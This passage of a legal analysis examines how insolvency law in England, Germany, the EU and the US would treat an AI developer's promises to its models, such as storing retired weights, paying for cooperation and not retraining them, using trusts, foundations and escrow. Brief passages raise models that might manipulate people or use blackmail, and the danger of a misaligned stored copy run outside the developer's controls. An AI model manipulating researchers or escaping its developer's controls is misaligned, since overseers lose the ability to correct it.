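The European Commission proposed a directive in December 2022 to harmonise parts of the member states' insolvency law. Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a text in November 2025, subject to formal adoption by both institutions. Such a directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, so German administrators continue to apply the current sections 103 and 119 until German law changes. A developer that promises 25 years of storage should expect the rules to change during that time.

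The most relevant part of the Commission's proposal concerns prepared sales, in which a company finds a buyer for its business before formal proceedings open and completes the sale soon afterwards. The buyer would take over unfinished contracts that the business needs in order to continue, without the other party's consent, unless the buyer competes with that party. The buyer would acquire the business free of the old company's debts unless it agreed to take them on. The proposal would also have let a court end unfinished contracts if that served the interests of the business.

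A bare promise to store a retired model would gain nothing from these rules and would stay with the old company, because a buyer can run an AI business without keeping the model. A contract under which an institute pays for access to current models might well be necessary to the business, and if the developer had put the storage promise in that contract, the promise could pass to the buyer with it. The institute could then hold a solvent company to the promise, but might have had no say in choosing that company.

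## Keeping money and weights outside the insolvent company

A buyer of an insolvent developer's business can acquire only what the developer owned, and the office-holder can deal only with that property. In England, the 1975 decision in *In re Calgary and Edmonton Land Co Ltd (In liquidation)* confirms that a liquidation covers the company's own property and does not affect other people's property rights. If a foundation already owns 10 million and a disk with a copy of the weights, a liquidator has no obligation or asset to disclaim, and a German administrator has no election to make.

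The developer has to make the transfer while it is solvent, because clauses that move assets on insolvency are subject to the restrictions already described. English lawyers would usually consider a trust first, while German lawyers would consider a foundation. In both countries an office-holder can sometimes reverse the transfer, and the rules differ enough to affect how early the developer should act.

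### Trusts of money and of weights

In a trust, one person (the trustee) owns property but must use it for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). The beneficiaries' rights generally bind the trustee's creditors too. A developer can transfer 10 million to an outside trustee, or declare itself the trustee of money it keeps. Either way, the developer's creditors lose access to the money as soon as the trust begins.

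Acting as its own trustee is cheaper for the developer but riskier for the promisee. According to International Insolvency & Restructuring Report's *Liquidators* (2022), a liquidator must establish which property the company owns for itself and which it holds for others. If the developer mixed the 10 million with its other cash and then spent most of the account, the promisee might not be able to identify any trust money. A liquidator who finds an unlabelled disk in a rack will probably assume the company owns it.

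English courts have generally been reluctant to treat information as property. A trust of "the weights" should therefore cover a particular disk, along with any copyright or confidentiality rights the developer has in its contents. The disk should also hold the software needed to run the model, and the trustee needs permission to use it.

For the payment promise, the parties could use an escrow agent, who holds the money until someone decides whether the model cooperated. The landlord's solicitors did something similar with the £340,000 in the *Bristol* case. But if the developer gets the money back after an unfavourable finding, its right to that refund is an asset for its creditors. If the chance of an unfavourable finding is 50 per cent, the creditors have an even chance of receiving 10 million, and the liquidator has a reason to press for a quick decision. The escrow terms should therefore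 specify who decides and when, and should let the agent pay for the inquiry out of the fund.

### Why an English trust needs a beneficiary

A private trust in England must normally have a beneficiary who can ask a court to enforce it. Wilde (2023), in *Re Denley*, traces the rule to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) and describes several trusts that failed because of it. One was meant to promote independent newspapers and good relations between nations. In another, the playwright George Bernard Shaw left money for research into a new English alphabet.

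A model cannot go to court, so it cannot be the beneficiary of a trust, and a trust to preserve it would have only a purpose. If the trust failed for lack of a beneficiary, its property would normally return to the developer, and so to the creditors.

The courts allow a few exceptions, for monuments, animals and probably religious rituals. A trust to look after a dead person's dog is perhaps the closest comparison with a trust to look after a model, but in *Re Endacott* (1960) the Court of Appeal refused to add to the list. Brown and Iwobi also explain in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* that a trust of this kind can last only for the lifetime of someone alive when it began, plus 21 years. If the deed named no such person, the trust would have to end after 21 years, four years before the storage promise does.

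Scots law may offer a better route because the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024 provides for private purpose trusts. The Act takes effect in stages, so a developer would have to check that the relevant part is in force. The Scottish reformers drew on Cayman Islands law, under which an enforcer makes sure that the trustee pursues the purpose. Under the Act, a court can redirect the property to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible or inappropriate, which would help if nobody could run the model any longer.

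Brown and Iwobi want England to follow Scotland, but the Law Commission's planned review of trust law has stalled. They also report the legal scholar Alexandra Braun's objection that such trusts create "funds of property that are unowned", which neither creditors nor beneficiaries can reach. A developer making promises to a model would want this result, but lawmakers who worry about companies hiding assets have good reason to be wary of it.

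### Human beneficiaries, companies and charities

A developer using English law can instead name human beneficiaries whose interests overlap with the model's. In *Re Denley* (1968), a company provided land as a sports ground for its several hundred employees, and the court upheld the trust because the employees could enforce it. Lawyers have debated whether the case allows some trusts for purposes. Wilde argues that it was simply a trust for the employees, and that a trust need not give its beneficiaries more than permission to use the property.

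On that view, a developer could give a trustee the disk and a storage fund, and name the researchers at certain institutes as beneficiaries with a right to study the model. The researchers could sue if the trustee planned to wipe the disk. But they might not object if the trustee retrained the model, so the trust deed would have to forbid it. Adult beneficiaries who together hold the whole benefit of a trust can usually end it and divide the property, though a large and changing group is much less likely to do this than three named professors.

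A company with a stated purpose does not need beneficiaries. The developer could give the assets to a company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders, and write the model's preservation into its constitution. The company would own the disk and the money outright. Its members can usually change the constitution by a three-quarters vote, although the founders can make the purpose clause harder to amend. The company's own creditors could claim the assets, so it should not run a business.

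A charity can last indefinitely. It needs no individual beneficiary, because the Attorney General can enforce its purposes. Keeping retired models for public research could count as advancing education. Acting for a model's own sake would be harder to justify, since a charity has to benefit the public. Animal welfare is a charitable purpose, but courts have explained this partly by its good effect on people.

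A charity could also hold the money for the payment promise if the model could choose only among charitable causes. This might be enough for some models.

### The landfill fund that went to the Crown

Even a properly separated fund can fail if its terms depend on something the liquidator can disclaim. *Environment Agency v Hillridge* (2003) concerned a landfill operator required to set money aside for its obligations under a waste licence. According to the law firm BLG (2004), Hillridge paid more than £350,000 into a joint trust account with the Environment Agency in 2000. It went into voluntary liquidation the following year, when closing the site and looking after it would still have cost about £500,000. The liquidators disclaimed the licence, as *Celtic Extraction* allowed.

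The court held that neither the company nor the agency could have the money, for reasons set out in Estates Gazette's *Environment Agency v Hillridge Ltd and others*. The fund was part of the terms on which Hillridge held the licence, so the liquidators gave up the company's interest in the fund when they disclaimed the licence. A company cannot fairly keep property while escaping the liabilities that go with it. The agency could use the fund only to cover work done under a particular statutory power, which existed only while the licence was in force. The money therefore had no owner and passed to the Crown.

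A developer could easily make the same mistake. It might put 1 million into a joint account with the foundation as security for "costs incurred under the storage agreement". If a liquidator then disclaimed the agreement, nobody could incur costs under it, and the money might go to the Crown while the storage bills went unpaid. The deed should let the foundation spend the fund on storage whether or not the agreement survives, and name someone to receive whatever is left. Similarly, an escrow agent's duty to pay should depend on the finding about the model's conduct, not on whether the developer's contract is still in force.

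### Taking property out of a German estate

Under section 47 of the Insolvency Code, anyone who can show that an asset does not belong to the estate can remove it without having to claim alongside the creditors. Schultze & Braun's translation uses the term "segregation" for this. If the foundation owns a disk in the developer's data hall, the administrator has to hand it over.

If the developer or its administrator has sold the disk without permission, section 48 lets the foundation claim the price, provided the buyer has not yet paid or the estate still holds the money separately. But the money will not recover the weights if the buyer has wiped the disk.

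German law has no general equivalent of the English trust. The nearest arrangement is the *Treuhand*, in which the holder is the property's full legal owner but agrees by contract to hold it for someone else. If the holder becomes insolvent, courts let that other person reclaim the property only in limited circumstances, mainly where that person originally handed it over or where the holder keeps it in an identifiable trust account. A developer that merely declares that it holds its own disk for a foundation has probably not protected the disk, although the same declaration could create a valid trust in England.

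An outside trustee that acts only for the developer does not solve the problem. The property still belongs to the developer in economic terms, so the administrator can demand it back. The trustee's instructions from the developer also end when the proceedings open, as does any power of attorney over the estate's assets. An outside expert's contract may end then too. If stopping work would be dangerous, the trustee must carry on until the administrator can take over, and its costs for that time have priority. This might keep the files safe for a short while.

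German employers face a similar problem when they set money aside for pensions. They often use a trustee that owes duties to both the employer and the people promised pensions. A developer could use the same arrangement for the payment promise, but the courts tend to treat the promisee's right as a form of security, which is weaker than ownership.

Under section 51, a creditor that holds property as security has only a right to be paid from it, up to the amount of its claim. Suppose the developer kept 10 million at a bank and assigned its claim against the bank to the foundation as security. The administrator might be able to collect the money and deduct a flat 4 per cent for assessing the foundation's rights and 5 per cent for realising the asset, although the 5 per cent is reduced if the actual costs were much lower. At the full rates, the foundation would receive 9.1 million after a favourable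 finding, compared with at most 400,000 as an ordinary creditor. Security helps much less with the promise to store the model, because a right to be paid from the sale of a disk does not preserve the model.

### The German foundation

A foundation (*Stiftung*) is a legal person with a purpose and assets but no members or shareholders. The founder writes its charter, promises it assets and applies to a state authority for recognition. The authority then monitors whether the board follows the charter and the law. A foundation doesn't need a beneficiary, so its charter can refer to a model's interests without the obstacle that the English rule creates. The foundation owns its money and disks outright, and its purpose is hard to change, even for the founder.

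German lawyers generally think that a foundation may not exist merely to manage its own assets. A foundation set up only to keep one disk would come close to that, so a charter that also provides for research on retired models would be safer.

An ordinary foundation must preserve its capital and spend only the returns. At a return of 4 per cent, it would need 1 million to pay 40,000 a year for storage. The founder can instead set up a foundation that uses up its capital over at least ten years. About 625,000 would then cover all 25 years, not counting inflation or the board's costs.

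### When an English court can reverse a gift

Creditors who will receive 4 per cent of what they are owed have good reason to question their debtor's gift of 10 million to a foundation. Under section 238 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a liquidator or administrator can challenge a gift, or a deal in which the company received significantly less than it gave. If the challenge succeeds, the court makes an order to restore the position to what it would have been without the transaction.

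Section 240 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* limits this to gifts made in the two years before the onset of insolvency, which is normally the start of the liquidation or the first formal step towards an administration. The company must also have been unable to pay its debts at the time of the gift, or have become unable to pay them because of it. The court presumes this if the recipient is connected with the company, which is a reason to keep the developer's directors off the foundation's board.

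The court will not reverse the transaction if the company acted in good faith and for the purpose of carrying on its business, and had reasonable grounds to believe that the transaction would benefit it. The wording does not require the benefit to come from the recipient. A developer therefore has an arguable defence if it funded a foundation to persuade its model to reveal security holes, but would find it harder to point to a business benefit if it acted purely out of concern for a retired model.

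Now suppose that the developer gave the foundation 10 million three years before becoming insolvent, when it could easily pay its debts, and received nothing in return. Section 238 no longer applies, because the gift falls outside the two years. But section 423 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* has no such limit and does not require the developer to have been insolvent. It applies if the developer made the gift for the purpose of putting assets beyond the reach of someone who had, or might one day have, a claim against it.

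This is awkward for a promise to a model, because the developer wanted the money out of its creditors' reach. If the developer had emailed the model "our creditors can't touch this if we fail", the email would be useful evidence for a liquidator. The foundation would argue that the developer's purpose was to make an offer the model could believe, and that any harm to creditors was only a consequence. Courts do distinguish purpose from consequence, but here the offer was believable partly because creditors could not reach the money.

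On these facts the foundation would probably keep the 10 million, because the developer had left plenty for its creditors and had a business reason for the offer. The result could easily differ if the developer had already expected to fail. If the court ordered the foundation to return the full 10 million, ordinary creditors would share 50 million and their dividend would rise from 4 to 5 per cent.

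The risk also lasts a long time. According to The Gazette's *High Court reaffirms limitation period for creditor's claims*, an applicant has 12 years to bring a claim under section 423, but the limit is six years if the claim is essentially for money, according to 33 Bedford Row's *Section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986 Claim by Trustee in Bankruptcy*. In personal bankruptcy, a trustee's time limit starts to run only when the bankruptcy order is made. If courts treat liquidators the same way, even a very old gift could be challenged.

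### The same gift in Germany

In Germany the administrator would probably recover the 10 million. Section 134 of the Insolvency Code covers any gratuitous performance in the four years before the insolvency application, except customary gifts of small value. The developer's wealth at the time and its reasons for the gift do not matter. The foundation could argue that the developer received the model's cooperation in return, but this is unlikely to succeed because the Federal Court of Justice takes a strict approach to gratuitous payments.

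The foundation's best defence would only reduce the amount it has to return. Under section 143, a recipient that acted in good faith has to return only what it still has, including any lasting benefit from what it spent. If the foundation had spent 3 million on research grants that left it no better off, it would return 7 million, and the creditors' dividend would be 4.7 per cent. The foundation loses this protection once it knows, or should know, that the gift harms creditors. Giving the money to a second foundation would not help, because section 145 lets the administrator pursue the new recipient.

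If the company had paid the 10 million to fulfil an earlier promise, the foundation's claim under that promise would revive when it returned the money. But a claim to a gift ranks behind the claims of ordinary creditors, so the foundation would receive nothing.

A gift made five years before the application would be much safer. The administrator would have to rely on section 133, which reaches back ten years but applies only if the developer intended to harm its creditors and the foundation knew this. A developer with a steady 5 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 19 per cent chance of failing in the four years after a gift, and about a 10 per cent chance of failing within the English period of two years.

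Paying in instalments exposes more of the money to being reclaimed. If the developer paid 2 million a year for five years and made the last payment six months before the insolvency, a German administrator could reclaim the last four payments, or 8 million. Section 238 would cover only the last two, or 4 million, and only if the developer could not pay its debts when it made those payments.

As with clauses that take effect on insolvency, transferring a confidential copy of the weights is easier to defend than transferring money. Under section 129, a German administrator can reverse a transaction only if it harmed the creditors. If the copy would lower the price of the developer's own copy, the foundation could pay a fair price for it, and the transfer would then not be a gift in either country.

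### Tying up money and copying weights

Funding the payment promise in advance is expensive for a growing company. A developer earning 15 per cent a year in its own business would turn 10 million into about 20.1 million over five years, while a trustee earning 4 per cent would have about 12.2 million. The difference of 7.9 million is far more than the roughly 2.4 million extra that would compensate a promisee for a one-in-five risk of insolvency. A trust for the payment promise is therefore worth its cost mainly if the model also doubts that a solvent developer would pay. The storage promise is much easier to fund because it needs at most about 1 million.

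Copying the weights lets a thief target the foundation instead of the developer, and a foundation with a budget of 40,000 a year cannot match a large company's defences. The foundation could keep the disk offline and encrypted, and divide the key among five people so that any three could unlock it. The developer should not hold an essential part of the key, because its office-holder might lose that part or refuse to hand it over. Each safeguard also adds a way to lose access to the model permanently.

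If the model is misaligned, storing a copy with the foundation creates a further danger, since anyone who ran that copy would do so outside the developer's controls. The charter could let the foundation store the model but forbid it to run the model without an independent safety review.

To protect the restraint promise fully, the developer would have to give the foundation every copy of the weights, so that no buyer could retrain the model. The developer might do this for a retired model with no commercial value. If the weights were worth 5 million, the transfer would be a gift of 5 million, and an office-holder could challenge it like any other gift.

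### Trustees who act for a model

Once the assets are outside the company, the model depends on the people who control them. Redwood Research proposes a foundation to which the developer would make donations, each earmarked for a particular model. That model and the trustees would decide together how to use the donation. They might buy computing power so that the model could reflect on its values, give the money to a cause the model cares about, or invest it for later. The trustees would not be allowed to do anything illegal or endanger humanity on a model's behalf.

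The main advantage is that the model has to trust the foundation rather than the developer. Redwood also expects that an existing foundation would appear in models' training data and make later offers more believable. But it concedes that binding the trustees by law "might be pretty hard", and relies partly on choosing people who care about the task.

The law provides some checks on trustees, but none is designed for a model. Human beneficiaries can sue to enforce their own rights, the members of a company can replace its directors, and a German authority can intervene if a board ignores its charter. These parties don't have to consider what the model would have wanted. A founder could appoint an independent enforcer with money to go to court, and require the board to publish its accounts and the model's recorded wishes. Journalists and rival researchers could then at least see whether the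 trustees had kept their promises.

Cleo Nardo places this foundation halfway between giving models legal rights and relying on human promisees. In the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo suggests using whichever arrangement the models find most convincing. A foundation has a clear advantage over individual promisees because a trustee's personal debts or death should not put the money at risk.

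Several commenters objected to the whole idea. One worried that the models receiving money would be those best at manipulating people, and that prominent researchers would come to feel obliged to a non-human entity. Another feared that credible commitments would also make blackmail more credible. Both objections are stronger against a foundation with millions to spend and a duty to take a model's side. Limiting the trustees to a list of harmless uses would reduce the danger but make the offer less attractive to a model that wanted something else.

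Another commenter argued that nobody should pay a model until society can reliably detect dangerous AI systems, and thought that only a few of the people Nardo had listed could judge when that point had come. Nardo agreed that models should not control large resources before then, but supported small, harmless payments now to set a precedent. A trustee may therefore have to hold the 10 million for decades. English law allows most private trusts to last up to 125 years, and a German foundation can last indefinitely. But the trustees the model chose to trust will probably have retired by the time it is paid, so the founder has to decide at the start who will appoint their successors.

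## Which country's insolvency law would govern

A developer may have its head office, researchers and servers in three different countries. What an office-holder may do with the developer's promise to the foundation depends mainly on where insolvency proceedings open, even if their deed has a clause choosing English law. That clause determines which law decides whether the promise is valid, what it means and what counts as a breach.

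If a Munich developer signs a deed governed by English law and becomes insolvent in Munich, the German rules on election and rank apply, not the English rules on disclaimer. The developer and the foundation could not avoid this by writing "English insolvency law applies" into the deed, because the other creditors never agreed to it.

### Where proceedings can open

Within the European Union, except Denmark, Regulation 2015/848 places the main insolvency proceedings in the country where a company has its centre of main interests, meaning the place where it regularly manages its affairs and where outsiders can see that it does so. Courts presume that this is the country of the registered office, unless the company moved that office there in the three months before the application. Evidence that the head office is elsewhere can rebut the presumption.

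Under Article 7 of the Regulation, the law of the country where proceedings open governs how the proceedings affect the company's current contracts and how claims rank. There are exceptions for leases of land, employment contracts and property rights in assets located in another member state. So a foundation with security over the developer's account at a Dublin bank would probably avoid the deductions that a German administrator can make from secured creditors' money.

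A company may also have an establishment in a second member state, meaning a place where it does lasting business with staff and assets. Courts there can open secondary proceedings, which cover only the assets in that country.

A German court opens insolvency proceedings only if the company or a creditor applies. The directors of an insolvent limited company must apply or face penalties. However, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the court will refuse to open proceedings if the company's assets probably won't cover the cost of the proceedings. If a company's centre of main interests lies outside the EU, a German court can sometimes open proceedings limited to its German assets.

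The UK stopped applying the Regulation to new cases at the end of 2020 but kept the centre of main interests as one ground for opening proceedings. English courts can liquidate any company registered in England. They can also liquidate a foreign company if it has a sufficient connection with England, the liquidation might benefit the applicant, and the court has jurisdiction over someone with an interest in the company's assets. An American company can normally enter administration only if its centre of main interests is in the UK or the EU. A San Francisco developer with a small London office might therefore face an English liquidation but probably not an administration.

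### Qimonda's patents

Insolvency proceedings in one country often require help from courts in another. Qimonda, a German memory chip maker, applied for insolvency in Munich in January 2009. Its administrator, Michael Jaffé, closed the business and began selling its remaining assets, mainly about 10,000 patents, some 4,000 of them American. The Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described what happened to the patents in *Dr. Michael Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Company* (2013).

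About 420,000 patents overlap in the semiconductor industry, and a manufacturer cannot design a new chip around all of them, so manufacturers license their patents to each other. In a cross-licence, each company in effect promises not to sue the other. Qimonda's partners had mostly given it licences instead of cash, and once Qimonda stopped making chips, it had no use for those licences.

At Jaffé's request, a bankruptcy court in Virginia recognised the German proceedings and gave him control of Qimonda's American assets. He then wrote to the licensees, invoking section 103 of the German Insolvency Code and declaring that their licences were no longer enforceable. He meant to sell new ones for cash. Samsung and another chip maker, Elpida, replied that they were keeping their American licences under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Unlike section 103, section 365(n) lets a licensee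 of intellectual property keep its rights after an insolvent licensor rejects the contract, provided it goes on paying any royalties.

The bankruptcy judge at first ruled for Jaffé, reasoning that German law should govern all the licences together. On appeal, the district court told him to weigh the licensees' interests against Qimonda's. Jaffé then offered to license the patents again on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with arbitration if the parties could not agree on a price. His expert estimated that the new licences would earn about $47 million a year, a small fraction of what the licensees spent on research.

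The licensees answered that they had built factories in reliance on the old licences. One expert said a new chip factory could cost more than $5 billion, and a patent owner can demand far more once a factory is running than before anyone builds it. The judge accepted this after a four-day hearing. Even a fair royalty would come too late for the licensees to design around the patents. Jaffé might also sell the patents to a buyer that later became insolvent in Germany, which would put the new licences at risk too.

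The appeals court upheld the decision in December 2013. Before an American court gives a foreign administrator control of assets in the United States, it must ensure that creditors and other interested parties are sufficiently protected. The judges held that this required weighing the harm to each side, and that the bankruptcy judge had done so reasonably. He had also found that cancelling the licences would be manifestly contrary to American public policy, but the appeals court did not rely on that ground.

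The US government had urged the court to reverse the ruling because it thought American law could not restrict how a German administrator used German law in Germany. The judges replied that the ruling did not impose such a restriction. Jaffé had asked for power over American patents, and the lower court had attached a condition to that power.

The same cross-licence could therefore survive for the American patents and end for the others. The American courts assumed, without deciding, that Jaffé was right about German law. A German court might have disagreed, because the election does not apply to a fully performed licence.

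### What Qimonda means for a model

A foundation should be cautious about relying on this decision. Jaffé needed American courts because a patent owner has to sue to stop an infringer. An administrator who wants to delete a model from a server in Virginia may need only the account password. If the hosting company refused to cooperate, or American creditors tried to seize the server, the administrator might need an American court's help. The foundation could then ask the court to require that the files be copied first.

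Section 365(n) also covers few of the promises a developer might make about a model. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, weights protected as trade secrets probably count as intellectual property. A research institute with a licence to run a retired model could therefore probably keep the licence. But promises to store files or pay money are not licences. In the restraint promise, the developer agrees to refrain from something, as in a cross-licence, but the foundation gets no right to use the weights, so section 365(n) probably would not protect the promise.

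### The Gibbs rule

English courts also protect English-law contracts from foreign insolvency procedures. In *Antony Gibbs & Sons v La Société Industrielle et Commerciale des Métaux* (1890), a French company refused to take copper it had agreed to buy from London merchants. The company went into liquidation in France and argued that this had discharged its liability. The Court of Appeal let the merchants claim damages in England because they had contracted under English law and had never agreed to let French law release the buyer. The UK Government's *Implementation of two UNCITRAL Model Laws on Insolvency* (2023) states the general rule that proceedings under one country's law cannot discharge or compromise a contract governed by another's.

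Suppose the Munich developer survives through an insolvency plan that pays ordinary creditors 4 per cent and releases the rest of their claims. Researchers later find that the model cooperated. In Germany the developer owes the foundation 400,000, but in England it still owes the full 10 million if the foundation took no part in the German proceedings. If the developer has 3 million in a London bank account, the foundation could sue and try to collect that money.

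The rule could be even more helpful to a foundation that gave nothing for its deed. A German plan releases subordinated claims in full unless it provides otherwise, so the foundation would have nothing left to claim in Germany.

However, a foundation that files a claim in the German proceedings probably accepts their result and loses the benefit of *Gibbs*. It would have to choose between a small but likely dividend and a larger claim that may be worthless. If the developer has no assets in England, the foundation would have to collect elsewhere, and a German court is unlikely to help it collect a debt that a German plan has released. If the developer is wound up and ceases to exist, the foundation may have nobody to sue.

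The foundation may also have to wait, because an English court can recognise the German proceedings under the Cross-Border Insolvency Regulations 2006 and halt lawsuits against the developer. In 2018 the Court of Appeal refused to make such a halt permanent for an Azerbaijani bank, because that would have defeated the English-law rights of creditors who had not accepted the bank's restructuring in Azerbaijan.

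The *Gibbs* rule has little effect when an administrator simply refuses to perform. Under German law the refusal does not extinguish the contract, so an English court has no discharge to disregard. The rule also does not require anyone to store the weights.

Clauses that end a contract on insolvency can also have different effects in the two countries. In *Fibria Celulose v Pan Ocean* (2014), the administrator of a Korean shipping company asked an English court to stop a customer from using such a clause in an English-law contract. The clause may have been void in Korea, but the judge held that the 2006 Regulations did not let him apply Korean insolvency law to it. If a German developer became insolvent, an English court might similarly enforce a clause that a German court would hold void under section 119.

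Many practitioners want Parliament to settle the future of *Gibbs*, and the government has postponed the decision. In 2022 it consulted on a model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, that would help courts enforce insolvency judgments from other countries. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK Government moves to adopt new UNCITRAL Model Laws on crossborder insolvency*, adopting it in full would abolish *Gibbs*. The government therefore proposed adopting only Article X, under which English judges could recognise a foreign insolvency judgment but could still refuse if *Gibbs* applied.

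The consultation drew only ten responses, but several respondents argued that the government should settle its position on *Gibbs* first. Some feared that wide judicial discretion would make English law less predictable for financial markets. The government agreed in July 2023 to do more work before legislating. Solicitors Journal's *UK restructuring and insolvency in a changing legal landscape* reports limited progress since then and describes momentum in 2026 as uncertain, although the Insolvency Service confirmed in 2025 that it still intended to adopt the model law, subject to further consultation. A foundation with a 25-year deed therefore cannot be sure that *Gibbs* will still apply throughout the deed's term.

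### Builder.ai's American and British companies

The collapse of Builder.ai shows how unevenly a group can enter insolvency. The London-based business sold AI-assisted app development and was once worth about $1.5 billion. In May 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* reported that a lender had taken $37 million from its accounts, leaving it with $5 million. Its chief executive planned separate filings in India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the US and the UK, according to Outlook Business' *Why Microsoft-Backed AI Start-Up 'Builder.ai' Is Going Bankrupt*.

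The company that filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025 was the group's parent, Engineer.ai Corp., though news reports often described the American case as the bankruptcy of a British startup. It entered Chapter 7, an American liquidation in which a trustee sells the assets. *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (Zigterman, 2025) put the company's liabilities at more than $50 million.

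The British company, Engineer.ai Global Limited, did not enter a British insolvency procedure at the time of the American filing. Sky News' *Administrators lined up for UK arm of Microsoft-backed Builder.ai* (2025) reported in June that a firm was ready to act as administrator and that it was unclear whether the British companies still held any meaningful assets. Two months after that filing, BusinessCloud (2025) found that nobody had appointed administrators. About 200 former British staff could not claim redundancy pay from the government because the claim form required a case number from a formal insolvency procedure.

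Unity Marketing, a creditor, petitioned the High Court on 17 July to wind up the British company. The London Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2025) gives 10 September as the hearing date. Companies House's *Filing history for ENGINEER.AI GLOBAL LIMITED* still showed no insolvency filing on 23 September, and a commercial database listed the company as active in early November. These records do not establish that the company entered liquidation or administration.

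If Engineer.ai Global had promised to store a model, the foundation would have had no British office-holder to approach during those months. Neither a moratorium nor the ban on insolvency termination clauses would yet have applied, so a hosting company could have closed the account. The Delaware trustee controlled the parent's shares in its subsidiaries, but not the subsidiaries' property. German directors have less time to delay, because they must apply for insolvency proceedings within three weeks of the company becoming unable to pay its debts.

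### Promises within a corporate group

An American developer's London or Munich subsidiary is a separate company, with its own assets and creditors. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Eurofood* (2006), a case about an Irish subsidiary of the Italian food group Parmalat, that a parent's control over a subsidiary's decisions does not by itself move the subsidiary's centre of main interests. A Munich subsidiary that does real business in Munich will therefore normally go through German insolvency proceedings, even if a Californian parent controls its decisions.

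The foundation needs to know which company made the promise and which one holds the weights.

| Company that made the promise | Company that holds the weights | If both companies fail |
|---|---|---|
| American parent | American parent | An American court will normally deal with both |
| London subsidiary | American parent | The English liquidator may disclaim the promise, but has no weights to hand over |
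| American parent | London subsidiary | The English liquidator can sell or wipe the files, and the subsidiary owes the foundation nothing |
| Munich subsidiary | Munich subsidiary | The German administrator controls the files and may be able to refuse to perform |

Anthropic's published commitment runs for the lifetime of "Anthropic as a company", which most naturally means the American parent. The failure of a British or German subsidiary would therefore not affect the commitment. If the parent failed, an American court would normally decide what happened to the commitment. English or German rules would matter only if proceedings also opened in one of those countries or the American office-holder needed help from a court there.

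A subsidiary's promise can survive its parent's insolvency. If only the American parent fails, its trustee may sell the shares in a solvent London subsidiary. A share sale, unlike a sale of the business, changes only the subsidiary's owner, so the subsidiary still owes the foundation whatever it promised. But if the subsidiary has neither money nor the model weights, its promise is worth little from the start.

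The foundation can reduce the risk by asking both companies to make the promise. Suppose each promises the same 10 million, the model has cooperated, and the parent's creditors receive 4 per cent of their claims while the London subsidiary's receive 20 per cent. Ignoring any discount for early payment, the foundation can generally claim the full amount from each company until it has received 10 million in total. It would get 400,000 from the parent and 2 million from the subsidiary. If the parent alone had promised, the foundation would get only 400,000.

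The foundation needs the restraint promise from every company in the group that holds a copy of the weights. Developers often run a model on servers in several countries, and a subsidiary that has not made the promise could retrain or sell its copy.
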